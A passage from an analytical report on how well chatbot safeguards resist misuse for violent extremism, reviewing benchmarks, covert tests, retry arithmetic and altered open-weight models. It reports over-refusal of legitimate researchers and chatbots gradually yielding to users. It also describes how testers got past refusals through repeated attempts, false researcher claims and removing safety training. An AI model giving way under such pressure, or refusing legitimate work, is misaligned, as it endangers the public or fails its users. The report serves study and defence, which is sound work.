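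Training examples also cover some subjects and languages much better than others. A developer with mostly English-speaking staff can more easily write, check and correct examples in English. Only some of what the model learns carries over to other languages, and fewer people at the company can spot its mistakes there. Slang, coded expressions and the names of small local groups cause similar problems even in English.

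Developers put special effort into the most serious dangers. Anthropic's tests of how much its models could help someone do harm focus on cyberattacks, high-yield explosives, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is sensible, since a mistake there could kill far more people, but questions about small-unit tactics or ordinary guns may get less attention as a result.

Training a model to be cautious can also conflict with training it to be helpful, because the same process teaches both and changes the same parameters. If raters penalise every risky answer, the model starts to refuse harmless questions, but if they penalise unnecessary refusals, it starts to answer some questions it shouldn't. Developers have commercial reasons to worry about unnecessary refusals, because people stop using a chatbot that lectures them.

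A developer can reduce the conflict by training the model to give partial answers, as OpenAI aims to do for historical and educational questions about violence. A partial answer is more useful than a flat refusal but harder to get right, because the model has to separate background from instruction within a single reply, and some details are both. For example, a historian may want to know why a bombing campaign became deadlier, and a full explanation might include the improvement a bomber would want to copy.

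### What a persistent user gains by retrying

A persistent user can get through even if each of these weaknesses is small. US government investigators got attack plans from popular chatbots in less than half a day, according to Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026). All four chatbots had refused at first, according to International Business Times UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

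Some simple arithmetic explains why an impressive refusal rate may not be enough. Suppose a model refuses a certain kind of request 98 times out of 100. A person who tries once has a 2 per cent chance of getting an answer. Now suppose the person tries 50 times and each attempt has the same 2 per cent chance, whatever happened in the others. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

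1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64

If a model refuses 98 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. The chance passes one half at the 35th attempt, and making that many attempts might take an evening.

Real attempts are not independent. The 2 per cent may be an average over requests that the model treats very differently. If it always refuses some requests, repeating them achieves nothing, so these differences lower the chance of success for someone who keeps sending the same request. But users can also learn something from a refusal about what triggers refusals, and a user with experience or training may have a better chance at the fortieth attempt than at the first.

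Bans lower a user's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts. If the developer closes the account after ten refused requests, the chance falls from 64 per cent to 18 per cent. Each replacement account allows ten more attempts, so four replacements bring the chance back to 64 per cent. The table gives the results for several invented cases.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one answer |
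|---|---|
| 50 independent attempts, each with a 2 per cent chance | 64% |
| One request repeated 50 times, where the model answers half of all requests 4 per cent of the time and the other half never | 44% |
| 25 attempts at 2 per cent, then 25 at 5 per cent as the user learns | 83% |
| Independent attempts at 2 per cent, with a ban after the tenth | 18% |
| The same, with one replacement account | 33% |
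| The same, with four replacement accounts | 64% |

The figures for bans apply only if the developer notices ten refused requests and acts before the eleventh. If it reviews the account a week later, the user may already have the answer. A user can also divide the attempts among several companies' models, so each company might see too few to suspect anything.

The calculation also makes success look easier than it is in some respects. An answer can be wrong or too vague to use, and a beginner may be unable to tell. A project may also need more than one forbidden answer. If it needs five and the user makes up to 50 independent attempts at each, the chance of getting all five is only about 10 per cent. By then the user may have made well over a hundred suspicious requests, each of which the developer could have noticed. This is the best argument for combining refusals with account monitoring,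 because the repeated attempts can reveal a user whom refusals fail to stop.

Repeated attempts reduce the benefit of better training. Halving the chance of success on each attempt, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, reduces the chance of at least one success over 50 independent attempts from 64 per cent to just under 40 per cent. The model would have to refuse about 999 in every 1,000 such requests to bring that chance below 5 per cent. A developer may be able to achieve this for a narrow subject with few legitimate uses, but for violence in general the model would probably have to refuse a great many harmless questions as well.

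### The cost of refusing more

Among harmless users, refusals are most likely to hurt people whose work involves studying or countering violent extremism. A content moderator may need to know whether a song in an unfamiliar language praises a terrorist group. A journalist may want to compare a new manifesto with older ones to see what the writer copied. Historians ask how armed groups raised money and chose their methods. A counter-extremism worker needs an accurate statement of a recruiter's argument before answering it, and can't get one from a model that refuses to state it.

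These people ask about the same groups, texts and events as violent extremists, and may ask much more often because it is their job. A model trained to treat the subject as suspicious would regularly refuse them. A supporter of one of these groups might hardly notice such refusals, because they already have its propaganda.

A refused professional may reword the request until it works, as a refused extremist does. OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards" and Anthropic forbids deliberate jailbreaking without its permission, so too many unnecessary refusals push honest people into behaviour that looks like misuse. This makes real misuse harder to detect. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher who checks, without being asked, whether ChatGPT would help a terrorist may be breaking its rules.

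Developers recognise that their safeguards can also block legitimate users. Google's 2024 rewrite of its generative AI policy allows some academic and research uses, as PPC Land's *Google updates prohibited use policy for generative AI with clearer guidelines* (2024) reports. Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they have broken its policy. These assurances protect a researcher's account, but a model trained to refuse a question still won't answer it.

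Verified access might do more. Anthropic offers adjusted safeguards to some people whose work is interrupted by its real-time blocks. It names one programme for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, but none for people who study or counter violent extremism. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners for particular uses, after considering who they are and what precautions they will take. A large newspaper or a police force could probably manage such a process, but a freelance reporter might not, and a small charity in a country where an armed group is active might find it even harder to prove what it does. Impostors would also apply, so the developer would have to keep checking the people it had approved.

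Most of the pressure on developers is to tighten their safeguards. In December 2026 a coalition of American prosecutors urged AI companies to expand their safeguards against people planning gun violence, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). An attack that involved a chatbot has identifiable victims and leads to headlines and lawsuits. But when a chatbot mistakenly refuses to help a historian, the historian usually looks elsewhere and the developer may never learn of the mistake. This difference might lead a company to become stricter than the evidence justifies, although any particular restriction may still be right.

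### OpenAI's changes of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT tells users about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators, including details that users could find elsewhere online (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). ChatGPT will not reconstruct an attack, including the weapons used and how the attacker got them, and it will avoid detailed comparisons of how much harm different attacks caused. People can still ask how an attack affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

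OpenAI said that these limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". This removes one of the weaknesses described above, because users cannot get a fuller answer by lying about their reasons if the model gives everyone the same limited one. But the limits also affect people with legitimate reasons. A criminologist who compares attacks to find out why some were deadlier than others needs almost exactly the information that the new rule restricts.

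Withholding detail that is already public fits the view that a chatbot can help an attacker even with public facts. Another plausible reason for the restriction is that some people fixated on violence study earlier attackers and measure themselves against them, and a tidy comparison of death tolls could feed that interest without teaching any technique. But the information is still available elsewhere, so the restriction will mostly make it less convenient for a determined person to find.

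The other main change depends on the user. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that could be misused when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of possible violence. The same question could then get a full answer in one account and a guarded one in another. Most historians and journalists would notice no difference, so this approach restricts legitimate users less than a limit for everyone. But it only works if the system recognises the signs correctly. It might mistakenly restrict answers for a novelist working on a violent book, and it would miss someone who reveals nothing or has just opened a new account.

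Under OpenAI's stricter rule for teenagers, ChatGPT will stop giving them practical information about weapons and security systems, even if the question looks harmless and the account shows no sign of violent intent. Constantin adds that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat with a user of any age who appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. A pause limits retries much as the bans in the calculation above do, but it is easier to reverse if the system has misjudged someone.

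OpenAI said the changes would start to reach users within weeks. Their effect will depend on questions the announcement leaves open, such as how old an event must be before it counts as history, and whether a massacre by an army counts as a mass attack in the same sense as a school shooting. A model trained on these limits will have to generalise from examples here too, so it will probably still give some users detail that OpenAI wants to withhold and refuse others when OpenAI did not intend it to.

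## Testing the safeguards: what benchmarks and covert tests found

Developers test their models before release and publish some of the results alongside the model in a document called a system card. GNET looked at several of these cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 lists extremism among the kinds of forbidden content the company tested. Anthropic's cards for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mention extremism as a scenario for red teaming, in which testers pose as someone trying to misuse the model. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has no similar passage. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these cards, so a good result could mean that the model refused to write propaganda, refused to help plan attacks, or both.

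Outside researchers also test the safeguards. Some build a benchmark, a fixed set of requests, and score every model's responses by the same rules. Others test covertly through ordinary-looking accounts and keep trying until they get the output they want or run out of time.

Published failure rates for individual models range from 3 to 100 per cent. Some models are much safer than others, but the rates also vary because testers asked different things, gave different reasons for asking and defined failure differently.

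### Refusals, hedged compliance and harm

The simplest score is the share of requests that a model refuses. The Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism published on 1 July 2026, shows how much this score can miss. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) gives the fullest account of the benchmark's method. Tech Against Terrorism listed about 150 ways of misusing AI for terrorism and tested 26 of them on 27 models. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed, available only through the developer's own app or programming interface. Each test was a single question in English, with no follow-up and no jailbreak. The team graded nearly 2,500 responses.

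Of the responses, 57 per cent were full refusals and another 15 per cent complied but hedged. Around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

Out of 100 responses matching these averages, 72 would look like refusals from their opening lines, but only 57 would be full refusals. The other 15 would be hedged responses, which also begin with a refusal. Of the 43 responses that were not full refusals, about 33 would give usable help. The remaining ten or so would presumably be too vague to use or repeat what anyone could look up.

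Models can rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of rate. Suppose one model refuses 90 out of 100 requests and answers the other ten with complete, accurate instructions. Another refuses 60, but its 40 answers contain only information found in an encyclopedia. The first model has the better refusal rate but is more dangerous. Tech Against Terrorism makes the same point in its press release, saying that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating."

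The pilot's averages give every model equal weight, although far more people use ChatGPT than most of the open-weight models on the list. They also include two copies of open-weight models that answered almost everything because other people had removed their safety training. If each model received the same number of questions, leaving them out would raise the share of full refusals from 57 to about 61 per cent.

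Every request in the benchmark was harmful, so a program that refused everything would get a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether the models ranked safest can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones or would also refuse historians and content moderators. To find out, a tester would have to include harmless requests that look dangerous, as developers do in training.

### Grading how bad an answer is

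Tests can also grade the severity of a response, as *XGUARD* (Abishethvarman, Chandna and colleagues, 2025) does on a scale from 0 to 4. A refusal scores 0, and ambiguous or suspicious content with no clear ideology scores 1. Sympathy for extremist views scores 2, explicit propaganda scores 3, and recruitment, logistical support or attack planning scores 4. The researchers put the limit of free expression between levels 2 and 3, but admit that others would put it elsewhere.

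Researchers made 3,840 requests by combining features such as the type of post, its subject and the kind of person supposedly writing it. They gave these to six small open-weight models and counted how often each produced extremist content. They then tried two simple defences on five of the models: training them further on safer answers, and adding safety instructions or examples to each request.

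| Model | No added defence | After further training | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 97% | 74% | 83% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 83% | 68% | 44% |
| Vicuna | 75% | 77% | 71% |
| Mistral | 71% | 76% | 66% |
| Llama 2 | 58% | 95% | 73% |
| Llama 3 | 3% | not tried | not tried |

The figure of 97 per cent is less alarming than it looks because Gemma's responses clustered at levels 2 and 3. Many were therefore expressions of sympathy that the researchers were inclined to tolerate, and relatively few were attack plans. Level 4 is also very broad, since it covers both recruitment posts and plans to kill people.

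Further training made three of the five models worse, Llama 2 by a large margin. The training examples replaced the most dangerous content with a standard disclaimer but left milder material unchanged, which may have taught the models to produce more of it. A developer that doesn't retest a model after safety training could miss a change like this.

The weakest part of the study is the grader. The researchers used Llama 3 to detect extremist content, so the model with by far the best score also graded its own outputs. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 97 out of 100 in a later test by Tech Against Terrorism, which suggests that self-grading does not fully explain Llama 3's score. But the grading was unreliable in other ways. When the researchers checked whether outputs had been put in the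 right category, such as propaganda or recruitment, they found that between 28 and 51 per cent had, depending on the model.

### Comparing an answer with a web search

Even a severe answer may provide no uplift, because the user might have found the same information through a quick web search. Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for this by having an AI agent run equivalent web searches for each request. Its testers collected what a competent person could have found in a comparable time and graded the difference between that and the model's answer.

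By this measure, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond publicly available information. Nine of those produced accurate, usable instructions. These results are stronger evidence than a count of refusals, and they partly rebut the objection that everything is online anyway.

The result still depends on how well the agent searched. If it missed a page that a hobbyist would have known about, the comparison counted uplift that the model didn't provide. If it searched better than a beginner could, the comparison understated how much the model would help a beginner. And "at least one" is a low threshold for a model that answered around 90 questions.

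Hadley says that confident nonsense gives no uplift, but describes checking accuracy only for the weapons listed above, so a detailed but wrong answer on another subject might have counted as help. He also doesn't report how often two graders agreed about the same response. Whether a plan is "usable" is a matter of judgement, so that agreement rate would be the most useful thing to know about the headline figure of one third.

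### What the user says about their intentions

The pilot tested three versions of each request, all with the same technical content. The user declared a harmful purpose in one, gave no purpose in another, and claimed to be a researcher in the third. Models complied with 17 per cent of requests when the user declared a harmful purpose and 42 per cent when the user claimed to be a researcher.

The two altered copies also affect these figures. If they answered nearly everything whatever the stated purpose, the rates for the other 25 models would be about 11 per cent and 38 per cent. The gap would then be slightly worse, with a claim nobody can check more than tripling the chance of an answer.

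"Compliance" in this comparison probably means something narrower than any response short of a full refusal. Across the whole test, 43 per cent of responses fell short of a full refusal. If compliance were defined that broadly and the three versions were equally common, the one with no stated purpose would have needed a rate of about 70 per cent to produce that average. Under a narrower definition, subtracting 42 from 100 won't give the refusal rate for supposed researchers.

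The testers considered all their requests harmful, so they treat the fact that models give more help to a researcher than to a declared attacker as entirely a weakness. For some questions, though, giving the researcher more is sensible.

Real attackers seldom introduce themselves as attackers or researchers, but their intentions may show as they talk. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, worked with the broadcaster CNN to test chatbots in this kind of conversation for *Killer Apps*, a report CCDH published in March 2026. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios on ten chatbots between November and December 2025. The ten were ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika.

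Each conversation began with two messages that suggested violent intent, followed by two requests for information. ASIS International reports that the messages contained clues such as racist language, antisemitic ideas or terms used by incels, an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. The chatbot could therefore have detected the danger if it connected the requests with the earlier messages.

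Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97 per cent of responses. Claude refused 68 per cent of the time and My AI 54 per cent, according to figures from the study quoted in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes* on the personal blog Collecting My Thoughts. Claude also discouraged the user from violence in 76 per cent of its responses, so in some of them it must have argued against an attack without fully refusing to help.

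Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, but also "eyebrow-raising". The study covers 720 responses, or 72 for each chatbot. With 72 responses, a rate near 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if every response were independent. Responses in the same conversation are not, so the true margin is wider. The results clearly distinguish Perplexity from Claude, but the gap between Claude and My AI could be chance.

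CCDH measured whether a chatbot kept helping a user who had just hinted at violence. That is a fair test of a safeguard, but a response counted as "helped" doesn't necessarily provide uplift. Some of the requests concerned possible locations, and naming a public building reveals nothing secret. The 97 per cent for Meta AI and the one third in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot measure different things, so it would be a mistake to compare them.

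The use of children's accounts also limits the results. Developers may apply stricter rules to teenagers, so an adult sending the same messages might have received more help. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Meta said it had taken steps to fix the problems, while Google and OpenAI pointed to newer models. Character.AI said its disclaimers tell users that all conversations are fictional, but a disclaimer does not stop a user from getting real information.

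### Uneven protection between subjects

An average refusal rate can hide large gaps between subjects. In the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, models refused around 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (how a group keeps its activities secret) and about planning and operations in which an AI agent would do some of the work.

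Some of these differences matter more than others. Knives are easy to get, and using one as a weapon takes little information. The low figure for improvised chemical weapons is more worrying, because developers say they put special effort into safeguards against chemical weapons. Either the models did not recognise cruder versions of the threat, or the requests were mild enough that some answer seemed acceptable.

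The samples are also small. Nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models come to about 92 per model, or little more than one question for each combination of the 26 kinds of misuse and three stated purposes. A figure for one type of weapon may therefore depend on the wording of a handful of questions. More questions would be unlikely to eliminate a gap as large as the one between 80 per cent and one third, but they could shrink it a good deal.

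Tech Against Terrorism ran a much larger test in October 2026, with hundreds of requests and more than 130 models. Some requests began with the user declaring that they were a terrorist. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

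The rule about a single answer reflects the danger well, since one complete answer may be all an attacker needs, but it also makes the result depend on how many questions the testers ask. Suppose a model gives such an answer to one question in 500. Over 300 questions, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.998^300, or about 45 per cent. Over 50 questions, the chance is less than 10 per cent. So if a later test asks more questions, a larger share of models can fail even though none has become less safe.

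The share also depends on which models the testers choose. The October test again included altered models, all of which failed, so "three in five" doesn't mean that three of the five best-known chatbots would help a terrorist.

### Long conversations

All these benchmarks use single questions or very short exchanges. Windeler and Rice argue in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* that such tests miss an important kind of failure, because safeguards can break down as a conversation goes on and chatbots become more inclined to tell users what they want to hear.

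For *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, tested how chatbots respond to users at different phases of radicalisation. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, by Tech and Social Cohesion, recounts that the companion chatbot Nomi at first resisted a user's complaints about feminism but gradually gave ground, and after ten exchanges said that it would no longer defend feminism. Nomi would have passed a test that stopped after one question. Opposing feminism is not violent extremism, but the same gradual shift would be dangerous in a conversation about whether violence is justified.

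Windeler and Rice's organisations, Digital Public Square and the Christchurch Call Foundation, built a benchmark called Elevate for conversations of this kind. The foundation grew out of an agreement between governments and technology companies after the 2019 Christchurch attacks. The team wrote scenarios based on public information about how people are drawn into violent extremism. A panel of experts, including people who work with those leaving extremist movements, checked whether the scenarios were realistic. An AI system then played the user in a conversation with the chatbot under test, and judges scored the whole conversation.

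Mackenzie Rice described the test of 11 chatbots to Jankowicz (2026) in the interview *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*. In some conversations the simulated user looks for information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or hold back part of the answer. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid pushing them further into an ideology. A refusal rate would be almost meaningless for the second kind of conversation, because a chatbot can pass without refusing anything, for instance by taking the user's unhappiness seriously and disputing the conclusion they draw from it.

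The judges often disagreed. Someone who is venting may sound much like someone moving toward violence, and Rice says people who helped design the benchmark differed over where the risk begins. A chatbot failed a conversation if a majority of the judges failed it. This rule prevents one strict judge from deciding the result, but a conversation passes even if two out of five judges think it dangerous. Anyone who uses the scores therefore needs to know how close the votes were.

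The simulated user also adds doubt, because a real person may get bored, lose their temper or change their mind when the chatbot objects. The expert panel can check that the messages sound right, but it can't tell how a real person would have felt after the conversation. Elevate can therefore show that a chatbot encouraged an extremist idea, but not that it radicalised anyone.

### The US government's covert test

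Unlike these testers, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines government programmes and policy questions for Congress, behaved like people determined to get an attack plan. They got attack plans from popular chatbots and describe the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

GAO chose Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini because they were the four most used generative AI platforms in April 2026. With the help of experts, it designed two scenarios, one meant to cause mass casualties and the other economic harm, and randomly assigned two platforms to each. The investigators then worked on each platform until they had a plan, which took less than 12 hours every time.

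Each of the four platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past the safeguards on all of them with techniques that GAO describes as common. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that each contained enough information for someone to plan and carry out an attack.

According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO tested each platform only once and did not disclose which platform had produced which plan. A single attempt can show that something is possible, but it provides very little evidence of how often it happens. Even if the chance of success on each platform had been only 47 per cent, GAO would have succeeded on all four about one time in 20. GAO warns that the time needed would vary with the subject and the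 user's experience.

The investigators also tested whether the plans were viable, but not how much the chatbot had helped. A skilled person with a library and a search engine might have produced something similar, perhaps more slowly. To measure uplift, GAO would have needed another team to work on the same scenarios without a chatbot.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, sent comments that GAO printed with its report. According to ABC News's summary, the companies said they continually test their systems, expand their safeguards and use several layers of protection to catch wrongdoing. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring.

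The point about several layers is partly fair. GAO judged each platform by whether the investigators got the information, so a safeguard that identified them the next day would not have counted, even though in a real case it might have allowed the police to prevent an attack. But some of the layers responded while the investigators were working, and the investigators still obtained their plans. The companies' improvements may have made this harder, but nobody can tell how much until the test is repeated. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, said that the companies regard this as an area of continuing research, but that the technology "in its current state" can be dangerous.

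### Comparing the results

The tests differ in almost every respect that could affect the outcome.

| Test | Models and date | What the testers did | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, pilot | 27 models, published July 2026 | Asked single questions with three stated purposes | Several measures, including usable help beyond a web search |
| Tech Against Terrorism, larger test | More than 130 models, October 2026 | Asked hundreds of questions | One complete mass-casualty answer, or a score below 90 |
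| *Killer Apps* | Ten chatbots, late 2025 | Hinted at violence, then made two requests | Helping with a request |
| XGUARD | Six small open-weight models, published June 2025 | Sent 3,840 requests made from a template | Producing extremist content, graded by severity |
| Elevate | 11 chatbots, 2026 | Simulated long conversations | A majority of judges failing the conversation |
| GAO | Four chatbots, spring 2026 | Kept trying until they had a plan | Producing a viable plan |

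Three of the tests included Claude. It was one of the two safest models in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark and refused most often in *Killer Apps*, but GAO still got an attack plan from it. A model can refuse most single requests and still comply when someone spends hours trying, since each attempt adds another chance of success. A developer that used only benchmarks could therefore easily be too confident. Covert tests alone would show it that its safeguards can fail, but not whether recent changes had helped.

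Hadley calls every figure from his pilot a lower bound because his team did not use jailbreaks or ask follow-up questions. That is reasonable for persistent users of the same models, but less convincing for users as a whole, because grading errors could have made the results too high and most people don't use the models that did worst.

Unlike a single covert test, a benchmark also lets a developer run the same questions on an old model and a new one and see which subjects have improved. The questions must stay out of the training data, because a model trained on them may score higher without handling new questions any better. XGUARD restricts access to its prompts, mainly to prevent misuse, and GAO removed details from its public report but shared its findings with the companies on request. Both decisions make it harder for other researchers to check the work.

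All the results also describe older versions of the models. XGUARD tested six models that were small even by 2025 standards, and it warns that its findings may not apply to commercial systems. CCDH tested chatbots that Google and OpenAI say they have since replaced with newer models. GAO removed details of the models from its report, so readers can't tell which versions failed in the spring. Moonshot, whose Kimi models were in Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, launched Kimi K3 about two weeks after the results came out. OpenAI introduced its new limits on information about weapons and past attacks after all of these tests except possibly Elevate. The current models aren't necessarily safe, and any claim about them needs a new test, preferably one that uses the old questions as well as new ones.

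None of these tests measured whether a real attacker would succeed. A trial with people would give a better estimate of uplift. Researchers could give two groups the same planning task, let only one use a chatbot, and have experts grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. This would show whether beginners can find, understand and combine the information, which a benchmark can't. The trial would be expensive and hard to run safely, and because the volunteers would only write a plan, it wouldn't test whether they could buy materials, hide from the police or face their intended victims.

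## Models and services the developer cannot watch

Testing before release never catches every problem. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can fix problems found later by retraining the model, blocking certain requests or banning the people who make them. It can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded, and only some of it when people use the model through another company's service.

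### Downloaded models

A downloaded model runs without contacting the developer, who receives no logs, has no account to ban and can't delete the copy. OpenAI could limit what every ChatGPT user learns about past mass attacks because ChatGPT runs on its servers. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a more cautious version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep using it.

Governments also lose a means of control. *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a government can restrict a closed model because a single operator runs it in one place and can withdraw access. Heath notes that Anthropic temporarily faced export controls on two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026.

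A downloaded model may still refuse a request, but the developer cannot ban a user who keeps trying. With a 2 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, a user who tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of getting an answer.

Someone who can change a model's parameters can also suppress its refusals and keep much of its knowledge, because refusal training leaves most of that knowledge intact. Two altered open-weight models, which anyone could download from mainstream sites, complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark.

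A model altered to comply with every request may not be useful, because the alteration can damage its other abilities. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) altered 21 open-weight models in up to nine ways and looked for the most harmful version of each that lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. All of these versions scored above 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, which takes account of how specific and convincing an answer is as well as whether the model complied. When the researchers ignored the damage to general ability, one model's knowledge score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A careful alteration can therefore make a model harmful without ruining its general ability. Most of the models were small, though early checks on two larger ones gave similar results.

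The two safest unaltered models in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. The benchmark included only four closed models, too few to show that closed models in general are no safer than open ones. It does show that a developer can publish an open-weight model that refuses harmful requests well if no one alters it. Falcon3's refusals protect against misuse by people who use the model unaltered, but its result is little evidence of how it would behave after someone altered it.

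### How many altered models there are

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 altered models, excluding repackaged copies, published between January 2024 and March 2026 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Other users had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times, usually in a compressed form that runs on ordinary computers. About 89 new altered models appeared each month until late 2025, when a tool made altering models much easier, and about 338 appeared each month afterwards. The company used an AI model to classify the entries and didn't check its accuracy against human judgements, so the totals are approximate.

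Few of these models seem to be made for violent extremists. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications that used or recommended altered models. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, and many others were for hacking, processing documents or sexual role-play. The company judged a quarter explicitly malicious, a category that includes fraud and malicious software.

Hadley calls an altered model on private hardware close to an ideal terrorist technology, because it is cheap, adaptable and unobserved. There is little public evidence that violent extremists have adopted it on any scale, but developers would have no record of such use. Boko Haram's units may have had no reason to switch, because they found mainstream chatbots' refusals manageable. Better safeguards on the popular chatbots could push more people towards downloaded models. If misuse fell on a developer's own service, the developer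 couldn't tell whether those users had given up or switched to another model.

Hardware still limits what an individual can run. In the 10a Labs collection, 41 per cent of the models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Hadley regards the hardware limit as a weak barrier because a company with enough computers could run an altered version of such a large model and sell access to it.

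### Hosted models that the developer only partly sees

Business customers often don't want a developer to keep their conversations, usually for confidentiality. By default, OpenAI may keep logs of what passes through its programming interface for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can have their content excluded. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), its staff can't read these customers' conversations even after an automated system flags them, and see only the category and severity of the alert. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

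A system that checks each exchange and then discards it can't connect a suspicious question on Monday with another on Thursday. Anthropic therefore began to require that exchanges be kept for 30 days with Fable 5, even for businesses. On 19 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was testing a system to find patterns across exchanges without showing their content to its staff. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' policies.

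Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement, announced in September, that lets business customers hold the logs themselves. Anthropic's automated systems analyse recent traffic and send any flags to the customer, whose staff review them. The arrangement reached public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

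This should work well for a bank trying to detect stolen employee passwords. Its effect on violent extremism is less clear, because the signals Anthropic names are stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological capabilities. A bank's security team also probably knows very little about extremist slogans, though it knows a good deal about fraud.

The problem is harder when the customer's product is open to the public. Cognition, which sells AI software engineers built partly on Claude, says in Anthropic's announcement that customer data and identities "never leave our side". If an extremist used a public chatbot built on the same terms, only the company running it could link the messages to a person. Companies differ in how well they handle this role. Engadget reported that Character.AI actively encouraged violence seven times in the *Killer Apps* test.

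Many firms run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access. Small ones may be able to see everything users type and generate but review none of it, since a firm with a handful of employees may have nobody to check flagged conversations. Some firms may also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that further training a model on harmless material, as a company might do to adapt it to its business, can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests.

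Other services advertise their lack of restrictions. 10a Labs describes one that offers 144 models, including versions of GPT and Claude alongside altered open-weight models. The service commissioned one of the altered models and reported that it refuses only 2.2 per cent of requests. If Claude refuses someone on such a service and the person then switches to an altered model, Anthropic sees at most the refusal, which looks as if the safeguard worked.

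The table shows who can see what.

| How people reach the model | Who can read the conversations | What the original developer sees |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's programming interface, default terms | The customer and, when reviewing abuse, OpenAI | Content for up to 30 days, sometimes longer |
| The same, with zero data retention | The customer | The category and severity of an alert |
| Anthropic, with customer-held logs and automated review | The customer | Automated systems analyse the traffic, and flags go to the customer |
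| Claude Fable 5.1 through Amazon's cloud | The customer and Amazon's safety reviewers | Amazon need not share the content |
| Another company's public product | That company, if it keeps records | The company's traffic, within the limits above, but often not the user's identity |
| An open-weight model on a small host's servers | The host, if it keeps records | Nothing |
| A downloaded model | The person running it | Nothing |

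AWS, Amazon's cloud business, described the arrangement in its announcement of Fable 5.1. The arrangement moves human review to a company that neither trained the model nor runs the product.

### Safeguards built into the model

When a developer cannot monitor how a model is used, the safeguard has to be in the model itself. One approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that could be misused. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed texts related to biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspect documents, and in one version a classifier then identified the harmless ones so that they could be kept. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training and caused no measurable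 loss of other abilities.

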